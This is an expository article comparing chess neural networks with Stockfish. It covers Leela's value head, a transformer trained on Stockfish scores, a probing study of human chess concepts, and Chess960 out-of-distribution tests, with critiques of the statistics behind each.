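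| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The two heads are in fact consistent with each other. If the value head predicts the result of playing as the policy head suggests, then its value $V$ for a position should equal the average over the positions one move later:

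$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\, V(s_m)$$

with each value taken from the same player's side. For the forgotten puzzles, the average on the right gives a 23.0 per cent chance of winning, close to the 21.6 per cent that the value head gives directly. The right move has a probability of 16.9 per cent and a winning chance of about 76 per cent after it, so it alone contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 points.

An evaluation function scores positions, so the value head's direct output counts as the network's evaluation. The policy head ranks moves, and its preferences for Stockfish's terms, such as king safety, describe how the network chooses moves. The two are related because both heads use the same activations, but a shift towards safe moves does not prove that the value head gives king safety more weight.

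Running the value head after every legal move and keeping the best result is a search one move deep. It would raise the average winning chance in the forgotten puzzles from about 22 per cent to at least roughly 76. Comparing that figure with Stockfish's static evaluation would be unfair, because the static evaluation involves no search.

The network's low direct score is probably a mistake by the standard of its own training. Sandmann's team ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the policy head would have learned from them. The search gave the right move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, and it was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. Self-play games from these positions would usually have continued with the winning move, so training on their results should have led the value head to predict a win. The researchers think such positions most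 likely never occurred in training, and that the network applied a cautious approach that works well in other positions.

The full engine corrects most of these mistakes. It finds the right move in 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when it searches only eight positions, 92.0 per cent with 128, and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. If the policy comes from layer 13 instead of the final layer, the figures rise to 75.3, 94.8 and 99.3 per cent. Leela's network therefore handles more tactics by itself than Stockfish's formula, but it still needs search for some of them.

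The same data could provide a closer test of the two evaluation functions. Sandmann and colleagues have computed Stockfish's terms before and after every legal move in 10,000 positions. A researcher could run Leela's value head on the same positions, keep only moves that leave the piece counts unchanged and no capture pending, and measure how well the changes in Stockfish's terms predict the changes in Leela's evaluation. Because each comparison would start from a single position, a lead in material could not explain any agreement.

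## A transformer trained on Stockfish's scores, tested on unfamiliar starting positions

Leela's network learned to evaluate positions from game results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, instead trained a network to reproduce Stockfish's scores. The network still disagrees with Stockfish about the best move in nearly a third of positions. Later tests on unusual positions, some using a related network, suggest that the level of agreement depends heavily on which positions researchers choose.

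### Learning from 15 billion scores

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion scores. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce them.

They converted each score from centipawns into a win percentage, using the same formula as Spinnato, and divided the range from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins. The network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, receives a position and a move as text and gives a probability for each bin. Its score for the move is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. Because it scores every legal move before choosing one, it in effect evaluates the positions one move ahead.

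Each bin covers 0.78 percentage points, which is 8 or 9 centipawns near equality but almost a pawn when one side leads by ten. Any lead above about 13 pawns falls into the top bin, and so does every forced mate. A smaller version of the network once chose a mate in five over a mate in three because both were in that bin. To stop the network from playing aimlessly in won games, Ruoss's team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them scored above 99 per cent, so the network's Lichess rating reflects a little search.

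### How close the copy is

The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs, where Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move reached 2713. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with Stockfish's 99.8.

The network trained for the first version of *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) picked Stockfish's best move in 69.4 per cent of the test positions. About 14.7 per cent of the test positions, mostly from openings, were also in the training data. Even if the network matched Stockfish in all of those, it must have matched it in at least 64 per cent of the new positions.

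The network's ranking of all the legal moves was much less similar to Stockfish's. The average Kendall's τ, the share of move pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, was 0.30. If there are no ties, they agree on the order of 65 per cent of pairs and disagree on 35 per cent. Most legal moves are bad, so many of these pairs consist of two moves that no strong player would consider, and ranking them in the wrong order has little effect on how well the network plays.

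Stockfish's short searches probably aren't the main reason for the low figure. When Ruoss's team trained and tested a small network on scores from searches ten times as long, τ stayed at about 0.26. The published version also gives the network's training and test losses, but it doesn't report a correlation between the two sets of scores or an average error in percentage points, and it doesn't hold material fixed.

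Chess masters who studied the network's games found its style more aggressive than Stockfish's. It often gave up material to expose the opponent's king, sometimes without enough in return. In one game it preferred to take a knight with its rook and scored Black as better, while Stockfish scored White as better. After two more captures, White's queen gave check and attacked Black's last knight, so Black ended up with a knight for a rook. One move after the rook took the knight, the network's preference already agreed with Stockfish's. This looks like another tactic that Stockfish finds by search, and the network had only imperfectly learned to anticipate such tactics.

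### What the scores contain

Even a perfect match would not mean the network had learned the classical formula, because Stockfish 16's scores come from a search that uses NNUE. Ruoss and colleagues say they used the December 2023 version, and the formula had already been removed from Stockfish by then.

They also describe NNUE as a network trained on the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. That description fits the 2020 network better than later ones, since the Stockfish 16 announcement mentions the continuing use of Leela's data. Nobody has published a comparison of the transformer's scores with the classical evaluation.

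### Six human concepts in four layers

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of this network for six concepts: knight outposts, open files and diagonals, control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, kingside pawn advances, and queenside pawn advances. The ordinary positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection for testing engines that has 100 positions per theme.

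They used three detection methods. The first adapts the method of Schut and colleagues. For pairs of positions with the concept, $r^+$, and without it, $r^-$, it chooses the weights $v$ by minimising

$$\lambda \sum_i |v_i| + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \max\left(0,\; v \cdot r_j^- - v \cdot r_j^+\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs. Setting all the weights to zero minimises this expression as printed, so the method must also depend on something the paper leaves out, such as a required margin or stopping the training early. The second method, logistic regression, predicts for each position whether the concept is present. Both methods use the activations at only one place in the input, the move the network has chosen. The third is a small neural network that reads the activations for the whole input.

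The first method scored highest, up to 85.7 per cent for pawn play in the centre, where guessing would give 50. Its lead over logistic regression may come from how it was scored. If its score is the share of pairs put in the right order, its task is easier, because comparing two positions is easier than judging each one alone. With two bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a probe that classifies 77 per cent of single positions correctly would order 85 per cent of pairs correctly. The two methods differ by about this much on kingside pawn advances.

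With logistic regression, accuracy was between 70 and 85 per cent in layers 2 to 5 and fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15. Accuracy also declined with the other two methods. The researchers conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the later ones depart from human concepts to produce strong play.

### What the labels measure

The suite's labels suggest a simpler explanation, because they describe the best move more than the position. Every best move in the knight outpost set is a knight move, according to its compiler (swami, 2009, *STS (v3.0)*). Some of these moves are retreats that prepare a better route, but Stockfish's outpost bonus rewards a knight that already stands on an outpost. The positions for control of the centre involve moving a piece to the centre and exclude pawn moves (Swaminathan, 2010, *STS (v12.0)*).

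A probe that reads the activations at the chosen move could predict these labels well from only which piece moves and where. The move's code already contains its start and end squares, so an early layer has to add little more than the type of piece. By the last layer, the network has to turn those same activations into a score and no longer has to keep the kind of move separate. The labels would therefore become harder to read there even if the network had never represented a human concept.

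The neural probe could have tested this explanation, because it also reads the rest of the input, where the information might survive. But its average accuracy was only 62.5 per cent even on ordinary chess. It has about 2,100 parameters and was trained on only 100 positive examples per concept, so its failure in the late layers is weak evidence that the information is gone. Fitting the probes only to the move's code and the type of piece would show how much the network adds.

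Some of the labels are probably also wrong, so a strong network may choose a move that doesn't match them. In *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, jomega gave Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, and it chose a different move from the suite's "best" move in 220 of the 1,500 positions.

### Shuffled starting positions

The researchers used Chess960 to test whether the network had learned general concepts or familiar patterns. In this variant, the pieces on the back rank start in one of 960 orders, the same for both sides, and the pawns start as usual. Memorised openings are of little use, but outposts and open files matter for the same reasons as in standard chess. Experts rated above 2200 chose and labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each concept.

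The table averages the reported accuracies over the six concepts.

| Probe fitted on / tested on | Pairs method | Logistic regression | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess / ordinary chess | 82.1% | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary chess / Chess960 | 73.9% | 69.3% | 55.1% |
| Both / both | 82.8% | 75.4% | 64.1% |
| Chess960 / Chess960 | 72.0% | 65.3% | 59.5% |

Probes fitted on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960 for every concept and every method. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, ranging from 1.5 for control of the centre to 11.7 for knight outposts. The researchers report falls of 10 to 20 per cent in the abstract, but only four of the 18 falls reach 10 points. They infer that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts.

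### Does the fall show memorisation?

Forty examples per concept are too few to measure most of these falls in accuracy precisely. If each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without it, an accuracy of 72 per cent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The accuracy on ordinary chess is also uncertain, so the margin for the difference is about 11 points, and no single concept's fall clearly exceeds that. Averaging over the six concepts reduces the margin to about 5 points if their errors are independent. So some overall fall is probably real, but the ranking of the concepts could easily change with new positions.

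Differences in labelling may explain part of the fall. The suite's compilers kept a position only if at least two strong engines preferred the same move, usually by a quarter to half a pawn, after nearly six hours of analysis. The Chess960 experts chose positions that clearly illustrated a concept, and the paper doesn't mention checking them with engines. If some of the experts' labels describe a feature already on the board instead of the best move, a probe that learned to recognise types of move would do worse on them.

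Material seems less likely to explain the result, though the study doesn't report the material balance for either set. In the first ten positions of the suite's outpost theme, material is equal by the textbook values in eight and differs by one or two pawns in the other two. Counting material in the Chess960 positions the same way would show whether the sets match. The count should include the total number of pieces, because a set from later in the game would also have fewer knights and more open files.

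The probe may also have learned patterns that the network doesn't depend on. Each layer has 1,024 activations at the chosen move, and a probe fitted on a few hundred positions can easily pick up a pawn structure that happens to be common in one theme. Its accuracy would then fall on Chess960 even if the network represented the concept the same way. The researchers don't report fitting probes to the raw input or to an untrained network. If accuracy fell just as much for those probes, memorization by the trained network would not be the cause.

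The results with both kinds of chess are evidence against a strong version of the memorisation claim. If the pairs method had kept its accuracy of 82.1 per cent on ordinary positions and 73.9 per cent on Chess960, its combined accuracy would have been 79.8 per cent, given 100 ordinary positions for every 40 from Chess960. The reported figure is 82.8 per cent, so one set of weights per concept seems to work reasonably well for both kinds of chess once the probe has been fitted on examples of each. Probes fitted only on Chess960 mostly did worse, but they had fewer than half as many training examples.

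### How the network plays in unfamiliar positions

Games provide more direct evidence that the transformer plays worse from unfamiliar positions. Ruoss's team had a 9-million-parameter version play Chess960 on Lichess, and its rating against other programs was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. They did not report this test for the 270-million-parameter network, although the probing study describes that network as playing Chess960 badly.

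Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained another network of 270 million parameters on the same collection of positions. It learned to predict Stockfish's best move instead of scoring each move. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also depend on openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides, while Stockfish searches as usual. Stockfish's NNUE also has the advantage of training on Chess960 positions, which the developers added to its data in Stockfish 15.1.

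The network had certainly learned more than a list of positions. It chose a legal move in 96 per cent of the shuffled starting positions, although the program did not restrict it to legal moves. It also played legally in nearly all positions with extra queens or other promoted pieces, which the researchers had removed from its training data. How often it chose Stockfish's first move varied much more:

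| Positions | Same first choice as Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Puzzles from ordinary positions | 70.5% |
| Ordinary positions from games | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 67.7% |
| Positions from games with extra promoted pieces | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 22.7% |
| Artificial positions with up to 15 white knights | 2.0% |

Unfamiliarity explains only part of this variation. A puzzle usually has one good move, so two strong players will often agree on it even if they score the position differently. A starting position has several good moves, and a side with three queens can probably win in many ways. Comparing scores instead of moves would avoid this problem if the sample also excluded positions that are already decided.

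### How the choice of positions changes the result

Positions with promoted pieces beyond the usual set, or with two bishops on same-coloured squares, made up only 0.43 per cent of the original data. If the network matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3 per cent of ordinary positions and 30.5 per cent of these, its overall agreement in a random sample would be 56.2 per cent, so the average would show almost none of the difference.

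The same can happen when researchers compare a network with the classical formula. The formula gives an outpost the same bonus wherever the pieces started, while a network may have learned an outpost's value only from positions that often occur in its training games. The two could then agree closely on ordinary games and differ widely on Chess960, or on positions where one side has three knights and no bishops. A high correlation on human games therefore supports a claim only about those games. To support a broader claim, a study would have to report the agreement separately for each kind of position, holding material fixed within each.
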